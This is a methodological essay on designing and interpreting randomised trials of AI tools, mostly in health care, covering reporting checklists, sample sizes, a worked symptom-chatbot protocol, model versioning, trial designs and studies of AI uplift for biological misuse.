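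Readers will also want to know how much the tool helped those who used it. A complier average causal effect (CACE) answers this better than a per-protocol comparison. In the simplest case, where nobody in the control arm can get the tool, it is

CACE = intention-to-treat effect ÷ share of the treatment arm that used the tool.

This keeps the protection of randomisation because it never compares users with non-users. But it assumes that being offered the tool has no effect on people who don't use it, and the Sichuan and Maryland results both cast doubt on that. The division also doesn't make the evidence stronger, because it enlarges the margin of error by the same factor as the effect.

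### What SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI require

Unlike a drug, an AI system can change during a trial, and small details of its configuration may alter what it does. Two checklists address this. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to the general checklist for trial protocols. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general checklist for finished reports. Both came from the same project, which surveyed 103 people, including clinicians, statisticians, patients and regulators, and then kept only the items that won at least 80% of the votes at a meeting of 31 people.

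The two lists largely match. They require researchers to describe:

- the tool's intended use and users, and the earlier evidence for it
- the version of the algorithm
- the equipment and connections needed at each site
- how the system gets its input, and what happens when the input is poor or missing
- the skill and training that users need
- the form of the output, and how it is meant to affect decisions
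- any plan to find and analyse the system's errors, or the reason for having none
- whether and how others can get access to the system

Researchers must also give separate eligibility rules for people and for data. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* uses the example of software that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays. A trial might select patients by age and also reject blurred images. If the researchers report only the age rule, a hospital with older equipment cannot tell that the software was shown to work only on clear images.

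*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that trials reported a median of 86% of the CONSORT-AI items. All the trials described what the AI system produced, but only 20% stated the system's version and 42% said whether others could access the system. Without the version, a buyer cannot know whether the product on sale is the one researchers tested.

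Both checklists predate today's chatbots, and neither has an item on prompts. For a language model, the version description should include the model's exact name and date, its standing instructions, any documents it can search, its settings and its safety filters. In AI Consult, rewriting the instructions could have changed the advice as much as a new model would. Screenshots should record the interface, because people respond differently to a pop-up they must close than to a bell they can ignore.

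Logs should record when the system offered help, whether the person opened it, what the system answered and which version produced the answer. Researchers can use them to measure uptake and trace a harmful answer to its source. But the logs contain private health information, so the consent form must mention them.

CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline by Liu and colleagues, calls for trial reports to state whether the AI version changed during the trial, but it does not cover systems that learn continuously. The simplest rule is to freeze the model, instructions and interface until the last participant has enrolled. A protocol still needs a plan for urgent changes, such as fixing a dangerous fault or replacing a model that the supplier withdraws. It should specify who can approve a change, require a dated record, and state whether the main analysis will combine the versions. Randomisation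 should continue throughout, so that each version has control patients from the same weeks.

### The 33 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of advice beyond medicine. Its 33 guidelines cover any randomised trial of how access to AI affects people, and draw on software engineering, economics, psychology and health research. Many of these guidelines, such as registering the plan, naming one primary outcome and making intention-to-treat the main analysis, are standard in medical trials.

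Others address problems that recur across AI trials. The guidelines recommend that researchers measure people's experience with AI before randomisation and define in advance what counts as using the tool. Researchers should also list the ways the tool might fail, including nobody adopting it, and say how they would detect each one. They should look for harms such as loss of skill and over-reliance, which few of the ten studies measured. The guidelines also recommend pinning the model version, because a supplier may otherwise update it without telling the researchers. Nobody has yet shown that following these recommendations improves trials, a limitation listed in the framework itself.

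Some of the advice suits explanatory trials better than pragmatic ones. The guidelines recommend giving the control group an identical interface with the AI switched off, and not combining the AI with training or a better layout. This isolates the effect of the AI, but a health service buying the whole package needs to know the combined effect.

The guidelines' advice on sample size could also mislead planners of field trials. Without better information, the guidelines recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which they call conservative. A trial planned this way would need only about 170 to 300 people per arm, even at the guidelines' strict significance threshold. But a rise from 60% to 64% in the share of patients who make a good decision is an effect of only about 0.08 standard deviations, and low uptake would shrink it further.

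### Should the threshold be 0.005?

The most contentious proposal is to require a P value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. A useless tool would then appear to have an effect in one trial in 200 instead of one in 20.

The argument for this depends on what share of tools work. Suppose that one in ten works, and that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a tool that does. Of 1,000 tools, 100 work and 80 of these produce a significant result. At the 0.05 threshold, 45 of the 900 tools that don't work also produce one, so 36% of the significant results are false. At 0.005, fewer than five of the 900 do, and the false share falls to about 5%. The guidelines add that early studies in a new field set precedents, and that researchers can analyse their data in many ways until something looks significant.

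The 0.005 threshold has serious drawbacks for a pragmatic decision. If a tool has the expected benefit, a trial designed to have an 80% chance of detecting it at 0.05 has only a 50% chance at 0.005. Restoring the 80% chance takes about 70% more participants. Recruiting them can lengthen the trial, which delays the decision and makes the tested version more likely to be out of date by the end. EAGLE, with a P value of 0.007, would have missed the threshold despite its 22,641 patients.

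A fixed threshold also ignores what the decision-maker could gain or lose. A cheap tool that a clinic can soon switch off needs less proof than one that replaces a second radiologist. The confidence interval is more useful because it shows whether the plausible effects are large enough to justify the price. A stricter threshold for signs of harm would be a mistake, since it would let a dangerous tool run for longer.

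The guidelines allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per arm, which would cover most large field trials. But the number of people is a poor guide to how much information a trial provides when it randomises groups rather than individuals. Maryland's trial had nearly 1,200 students per arm, who may have provided no more information than 70 independent students. A reasonable compromise is to keep the 0.05 threshold for a single organisation's reversible decision, and to ask for 0.005 or a successful replication before claiming that a kind of AI tool works in general.

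### A worked protocol: a chatbot for people with new symptoms

Suppose a regional health service has a web page where people look up symptoms, and must decide whether to add a chatbot. The trial tests whether offering the chatbot there leads more people to seek the right care within seven days.

**Participants.** Any adult who opens the page about a new symptom of their own can join, unless they have signs of an emergency. The page checks for these first and tells anyone who has them to call an ambulance. The trial's result will not apply to these people because they do not enter it. Before randomisation, everyone else reads a short consent notice covering the chatbot's logs and access to their health records, then describes their symptom in a few sentences. This gives the researchers the same information from both arms, but writing the description may itself help people think.

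**Randomisation and comparison.** A computer assigns each person to one of two pages. Both pages give the usual advice, but only the first has a link to the chatbot at the top. People in both arms may use anything else they like, including other chatbots. Nobody receives reminders. Patients seldom advise one another about the same symptom, so individual randomisation is safe, except that people in the same household go to the same arm. Only a person's first symptom counts.

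**Outcome.** Two doctors read each description, without knowing the person's trial arm or what they did, and choose the right level of care, from staying at home to an emergency department. A third doctor settles disagreements. The researchers compare this judgement with what the person did, which they learn from health records and a text message on day seven. If someone neither replies nor appears in the records, the researchers assume in the main analysis that they stayed at home, and they test other assumptions in further analyses. They report missed care and needless care separately.

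**Sample size.** Without the chatbot, 60% of people are expected to seek the right care. The service hopes that using it raises this to 64%. The formula from the Kenyan trial gives, for each arm,

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.64 × 0.36] ÷ 0.04² = 7.85 × 0.4704 ÷ 0.0016, or about 2,300.

That would be enough if everyone offered the chatbot used it. If only 40% do, and it changes nothing for the rest, the expected difference between the arms is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points. The share in the chatbot arm is then 61.6%, and

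*n* = 7.85 × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.616 × 0.384] ÷ 0.016² = 7.85 × 0.4765 ÷ 0.000256, or about 14,600.

The number is 6.25 times as large (1/0.4²). The table gives the number for other levels of uptake and for the stricter threshold.

| Share who use the chatbot | Expected difference | People per arm, threshold 0.05 | People per arm, threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 points | 2,300 | 3,900 |
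| 60% | 2.4 points | 6,500 | 11,000 |
| 40% | 1.6 points | 14,600 | 24,800 |
| 20% | 0.8 points | 58,700 | 99,500 |

A pilot of a few weeks should therefore measure uptake and test the panel's accuracy before the service commits itself. If errors in the judgements and records put 10% of people in the wrong category in each direction, a true difference of 1.6 points would appear as 1.28 points, and the trial would need about 23,200 people per arm. At three minutes per description, a panel of two doctors who each read 29,200 descriptions would need 2,920 hours in total.

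**Version and logs.** The service freezes the model, its instructions and the page during recruitment, which will take about 29 weeks if 1,000 people join each week. Only the independent safety committee can approve a change, and only if there is a safety fault or the supplier withdraws the model. The logs record which version produced each answer.

**Safety.** The committee compares emergency admissions and deaths in the two arms every week. It also reviews every case in which the chatbot advised someone to stay at home and that person went to hospital as an emergency within seven days. These reviews are essential because the totals could miss a large rise in emergency admissions. If 0.5% of the control group had an emergency admission, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the chatbot group's rate reached about 0.76%, which is about 50% higher.

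**Analysis and decision.** The main analysis compares everyone by assigned arm. With 14,600 people in each arm, the margin of error is about 1.1 points. If the difference is 1.6 points and 40% used the chatbot, the CACE is 1.6 ÷ 0.4 = 4 points, with a margin of 2.8. The service uses the 0.05 threshold because it can remove the link at any time. Before the trial, it also sets the most it will pay for each additional person who reaches the right care. If the chatbot costs £1 for each person offered it, 1,000 offers cost £1,000 and lead 16 more people to the right care, or £62.50 each.

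The 2026 guidelines suggest wording for results that names the population, the comparison and the period. Here it might read: "Among adults without emergency signs who looked up a new symptom on the service's website, offering this version of the chatbot raised the share who sought appropriate care within seven days by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.7), compared with the usual page."

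## How far a result carries: new models, other places and untestable uses

Even that careful wording applies to only one version of the chatbot, which the supplier may have replaced before the result is published. The most serious objection to these trials is that if developers release models faster than researchers can publish, every field trial describes software that nobody would now choose.

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult tested GPT-4o, which had a successor before the results were published. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025 and published their results on 26 June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after the last patient joined and more than ten months before the paper came out. It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o the clinicians had. The paper gives it as the "May 2025 release", although enrolment began in April. Either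 the version changed early in the trial or the date is a slip for May 2024, when OpenAI first released GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to reason better.

Larger trials make the problem worse. Enrolling the 139,000 patients that Bilal Mateen mentioned to NPR would take more than three years at the Kenyan clinics' pace.

Most of the delay in Kenya came after the trial, however. Enrolment lasted 12 weeks and each patient was followed for two weeks, but the results were not published until almost a year later. Researchers could release the planned main comparison within weeks of the last follow-up call, before the full paper is ready. In Kenya this would have cut the time from first patient to first result from 14 months to about four, though GPT-5 would still have been released before that result.

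### What a better model would change

A field trial tests a whole service, and the model is only one part of it. Penda's coaching campaign, for example, roughly halved the share of visits with an unresolved red alert while the model stayed the same.

This shows that changing the service can change the result, but changing the model may also change it. In METR's November pilot, people using a newer model needed little more than half as much time for the same task as people using an older one. An old result is therefore a poor guide to how a new model will perform where the AI does most of the work, as in programming, and a better guide where a clinician or patient has to act on its advice.

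Habits and working routines may also change more slowly than software. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, argue that a tutor's model and interface may change quickly, while functions such as diagnostic feedback are more stable and the teaching aims behind them are the most stable. This is a plausible way to decide which findings will last, but they haven't tested it across versions. But habits can also change quickly. Regular use of coding agents among the social scientists in Anthropic's survey doubled between March and October 2026, and the developers METR studied became unwilling to work without AI within about a year.

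A better model may also not remove the main obstacle. In Kenya, reviewers found most of the red-alert advice at least mostly sound, but clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of it. A more accurate model would still have depended on officers to act on its advice, and a more accurate algorithm in TRICORDER would still have depended on GPs to open the app and hold the stethoscope in the right place. But officers might trust better advice more, and a review of red alerts cannot reveal problems that GPT-4o missed. The argument is strongest when researchers have measured each step and know where the benefit was lost.

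### Signs that a result has expired

Readers can judge whether an old result still holds by checking the conditions that produced it. A new model's release date or higher exam score is not evidence that the result no longer holds. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for deciding whether data from an old trial can help evaluate a new model. With small changes, the checklist can also be used to look for signs that an old result may no longer hold.

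| What may have changed | How to check |
|---|---|
| The AI's output | Run the new version on stored cases and count how often its answer differs |
| People's response | Compare current rates of use and of ignored advice with those in the trial |
| What follows the advice | Check whether patients still get the same tests and treatments, as quickly |
| Usual care | Ask people without the tool which other AI systems they use, and see whether their results have improved |
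| The people served | Compare their ages, illnesses and experience with AI with those of the participants |

These checks can show that there is less reason to rely on a result, but only a new randomised comparison can show that the effect has changed. A disappointing result becomes less relevant when the step that failed starts to work. If Penda's officers began to follow 60% of red alerts in full, for instance, the 2025 result would be a weak guide to the service. A favourable result is more likely to go out of date because the alternative improves. A chatbot that was better than a web search in 2025 may add nothing once the search page gives equally good advice.

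### Using an old trial to judge a new model

Researchers can sometimes estimate a new model's effect from a trial of its predecessor. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives the example of software that alerts clinicians when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. If the version in the trial raised an alert at a score of 70 and a new version does so only at 80, the trial covers every kind of case the new version will produce. Patients scoring above 80 received alerts in the AI arm, and the control arm shows how patients scoring below 80 fare without one.

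A new version that raises alerts at 60 is harder to assess, because nobody with a score between 60 and 70 received an alert in either arm. If a tenth of patients fall in that band and the outcome is survival, a trial of any size could only narrow the new version's survival rate to a range at least ten percentage points wide. Most effects that field trials are designed to detect are much smaller.

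Chen and Oberst also assume that an alert from a more accurate model does patients at least as much good as the same alert from a less accurate one, because clinicians will trust it more. They recommend including two or more models in the original trial to test this assumption and cover a wider range of outputs.

A follow-up, *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026), adds the assumption that patients do no worse after a correct prediction than after an incorrect one. This assumption can fail in breast screening. If a cancer would never have caused symptoms, a woman can be worse off when software correctly detects it than when software misses it.

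Nercessian and colleagues propose a design, BRIDGE, that reuses data from a trial of an older model to test a newer one. It reuses the results of patients whom both models flag as high risk, and concentrates recruitment on those whom only the newer model flags. The more the models agree, the fewer new patients the trial needs. Among the 5% of cases that the newer model ranked as most at risk, the share that the older model also flagged ranged from 2.5%, for two breast cancer models trained for different purposes, to 64.8%, for two sepsis models. In a simulated series of breast screening trials, the design cut recruitment by 46.6%. It assumes that clinicians are equally likely to follow either model's recommendations. Researchers would have to check this, because recommendations are not always carried out. In EAGLE, half of the flagged patients did not get the recommended scan.

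These methods suit software with a few possible outputs better than chatbots, because two chatbots seldom write the same answer. AI Consult is an intermediate case, since its green, yellow and red signals are easy to compare across models. Agweyu and colleagues plan to deposit clinicians' entries and the model's responses, so others could run a newer model on the same entries. But clinicians sometimes edited a record after GPT-4o commented on it, so the later entries may differ from what they would have written with a newer model.

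### Letting chance decide who gets the tool first

In a stepped-wedge trial, every practice eventually gets the tool, but chance decides when. The name comes from the shape of the schedule:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | – | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Group B | – | – | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Group C | – | – | – | Tool | Tool |
| Group D | – | – | – | – | Tool |

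The design suits a health service that has already decided to introduce a tool but cannot train everyone at once. It also gives hesitant practices a reason to take part, since every practice eventually gets the tool.

Its main weakness is that the months with the tool come later, on average, than the months without. Suppose the tool is useless but recovery rates rise by one percentage point a month for other reasons, such as the end of winter. In the table, the cells with the tool fall in month 4 on average and those without in month 2, so a simple comparison would make the tool appear to add two points. Analysts must instead compare practices within the same month, which they cannot do in months 1 and 5. Updates cause a similar difficulty. If the supplier replaces the model at the start of month 4, groups C and D never use the old version.

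The trial of instructor-designed AI tools at 19 universities used a two-step variant of this design, in which some classes started at once and others a term later. Companies could do the same when they release a product in stages. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that this adds little burden, because companies often cannot supply everyone at once. If a company chooses the order for its own reasons instead of randomizing it, early and late customers may differ, so the evidence is weaker.

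### Adding and dropping versions

A platform trial lets researchers add and drop treatments under one protocol with one shared control group. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested a succession of Covid-19 treatments this way. A chatbot trial could add a new version as an extra arm on release and drop an old one when the supplier withdraws it. Testing two versions against a shared control group takes three groups of people instead of the four that two separate trials would need. Each version needs to be compared with control participants from the same weeks, since usual care may change during the trial.

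This approach takes more planning, because researchers need rules for adding and dropping versions before they see any results, and an organisation to keep the trial running. They may also find it hard to show which of two good versions is better. If the old chatbot raises the share of good decisions by four percentage points and the new one by five, showing that the new one is better takes roughly 16 times as many people as showing that the old one is better than no chatbot.

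None of the trials in medicine, software and education described so far used the full design. Google's SymptomAI study used part of it by comparing five chatbots at once, but had no arm without a chatbot.

Adding versions without separate arms doesn't achieve the same thing. Paskov and colleagues explain that if everyone in the AI arm gets an update at once, the comparison stays fair but measures the effect of a mixture of versions. If some people get it before others, the comparison may be biased. Researchers may not know about an update. One practitioner found during planning that a model had started to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. One remedy Paskov and colleagues list is guaranteed access to a fixed version, which only the supplier can provide.

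### Continuing to randomise after adoption

A service that adopts a tool can keep withholding it from a small random share of people and comparing results, so that the comparison always covers the current model and the current alternatives. The Sichuan hospital's booking system, for example, decided at random for each appointment whether to send a chatbot link, and it could have continued to do so indefinitely.

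But if a tenth of people go without the tool, the comparison needs about 2.8 times as many people in total as one with equal groups (1 ÷ [4 × 0.1 × 0.9]). The symptom chatbot trial in the worked protocol would need about 81,000 people instead of 29,200. At 1,000 people a week, that would take 81 weeks, and the supplier might well update the model again in that time.

Withholding a tool that has proved useful also becomes harder to justify ethically as the evidence grows. Researchers could instead randomise people between the old and new versions at each update, so that everyone has the tool. This would detect an update that made the tool much worse, but would not show whether the tool was still better than nothing.

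### Silent running and short trials

Before launch, a hospital can run software on real cases without showing anyone the output. Staff can count the alerts it would raise, find records it cannot process and see where it disagrees with the current version. EAGLE ran its algorithm silently in the control arm, and Penda logged alerts that its control clinicians never saw. The method delays the launch, and someone must decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output reveals an urgent danger. It also cannot show how people will respond to the software, and it doesn't work for a chatbot that talks to patients, because what a patient writes next depends on the chatbot's reply.

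Harrison and colleagues favour short randomised trials that teachers run themselves and repeat as the product changes. Their trial tested Medly, an AI tutor, in English secondary schools for four weeks. A computer assigned science pupils either to revise with Medly for 30 minutes a week or to revise for the same time with any other materials. Pupils assigned to Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on a test of the same topic (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48).

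Running this trial quickly also had drawbacks. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 285 did not take the second, including 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the Medly group. If weaker pupils were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison is biased. The test was also closely tied to the material the pupils had revised. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary and propose to combine it with later trials, which would show whether the effect lasts from one version to the next. This approach works only for outcomes that appear quickly, and a four-week trial cannot count the cancers that appear between screening rounds.

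### Carrying a result to other people

A trial's average effect may not hold elsewhere, even if the software stays the same. If researchers know which characteristics change the effect, they can reweight the result to match the new population. For example, if a trial finds that a chatbot helps newcomers less than people who have used one before, researchers can give the newcomers' results more weight when estimating the average effect in a region with a larger share of newcomers.

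| | Gain in good decisions | Share of trial participants | Share of the new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot before | 6 points | 75% | 20% |
| Newcomers | 2 points | 25% | 80% |

The average gain in the trial was 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 points. In the new region it should be 0.20 × 6 + 0.80 × 2 = 2.8 points. Reweighting the results this way makes the prediction less precise, because it relies mostly on the quarter of participants who were newcomers. A trial with 1,000 people in each arm would predict the new region's result about as precisely as a trial in the region itself with 380 per arm.

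In Sierra Leone, the gain from Gemini was about 0.45 SD for pupils who began one SD above the average and 0.06 SD for those who began one SD below it. If the gain changes steadily between those points, the average gain in a school system whose pupils start half an SD lower would be about 0.16 SD, instead of the 0.26 SD in the trial. That estimate assumes that nothing else differs, and so that each school would also have a monitor who keeps the devices working.

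Reweighting fails when researchers have not measured the characteristic that matters. Suppose the chatbot trial had recorded only age, and the region had the same mix of ages as the trial. Reweighting by age would leave the prediction at 5 points, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Random assignment would not prevent it, because it makes the two arms similar to each other but not to the region's population.

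Reweighting also fails when a characteristic is the same for everyone in the trial. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to rural or public clinics. Every clinic in the trial belonged to Penda, which audits its clinicians regularly. An analyst had no unaudited clinics to give more weight to, so only a trial that includes some can show what AI Consult would do there.

### Misuse, which nobody can test in the field

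Researchers cannot study some uses of AI under ordinary conditions. Governments and AI companies want to know whether a chatbot would help someone with little training make a biological weapon, but no researcher can recruit people who intend to make one and randomly give half of them a chatbot. Researchers instead ask volunteers with no such intent to attempt safe tasks that require some of the same skills, with or without AI. Such experiments are called human uplift studies, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids the term because it presumes that AI improves performance.

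In trials of written and computer-based tasks, the benefit of AI ranges from no clear gain to a large one. A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) includes a 2024 OpenAI trial of 100 people, in which GPT-4 helped at most mildly. The largest gain in the comparison comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which 57 novices worked on computer-based biology tasks and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

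Work in a physical laboratory has produced much weaker evidence of a benefit. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a standard procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The paper reports that four and three, respectively, had succeeded after a second attempt, but its account of the individual attempts implies that only two succeeded without AI. With so few people, chance could explain either difference. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

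*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading chatbots, over 39 four-hour sessions. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

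Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers chose to pool all the tasks in one analysis, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. A model's high score on computer-based tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that its users will succeed in the laboratory, just as the Oxford chatbots' knowledge didn't guarantee that their users would make good decisions.

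These studies are much closer to explanatory trials than to pragmatic ones. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the control group's devices, gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, and switched off the filters that normally stop models from answering dangerous questions. The result concerns what the models could contribute without those filters, so it doesn't measure what a member of the public could get from them.

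The volunteers are also poor stand-ins for the people who cause concern. Most were students, paid by the hour, who had no harmful purpose and could not study between sessions. An average over such people may miss the few who matter most. If one novice in 200 had the skill and persistence to benefit greatly, there would be a 68% chance that none of the 77 people with AI was one. The tasks left out several obstacles in a real attempt, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success in the trial would not have shown that a novice could carry out the whole process. But an interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no benefit on one route to harm does not rule out a benefit on routes nobody tested.

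These studies also go out of date. The AI group in Hong and colleagues' study got access to GPT-5 with about a quarter of the sessions left, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few sessions. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because both models and people's skill with them will improve. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they might use it a few years after a model's release. The decision to release a model's files for anyone to download depends on that later use, because the developer cannot undo the release.

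Outsiders often cannot check the evidence. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, including seven studies of worst-case misuse. They expected security or commercial secrecy to keep three of the studies from being published. Their picture is incomplete because only one interviewee worked for an AI company. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose that developers give sensitive details of their safety tests to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement alongside the results.

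Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop aiming for statistical significance in such studies and instead record in detail where people get stuck and how AI helps them. Those records would help in designing safeguards but would not show how much AI raises the risk. Paskov and colleagues recommend that policymakers draw on several studies with different designs, together with forecasts and scenarios of what might go wrong. A single trial that finds no significant benefit gives a developer weak grounds for relaxing safeguards, particularly if the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.
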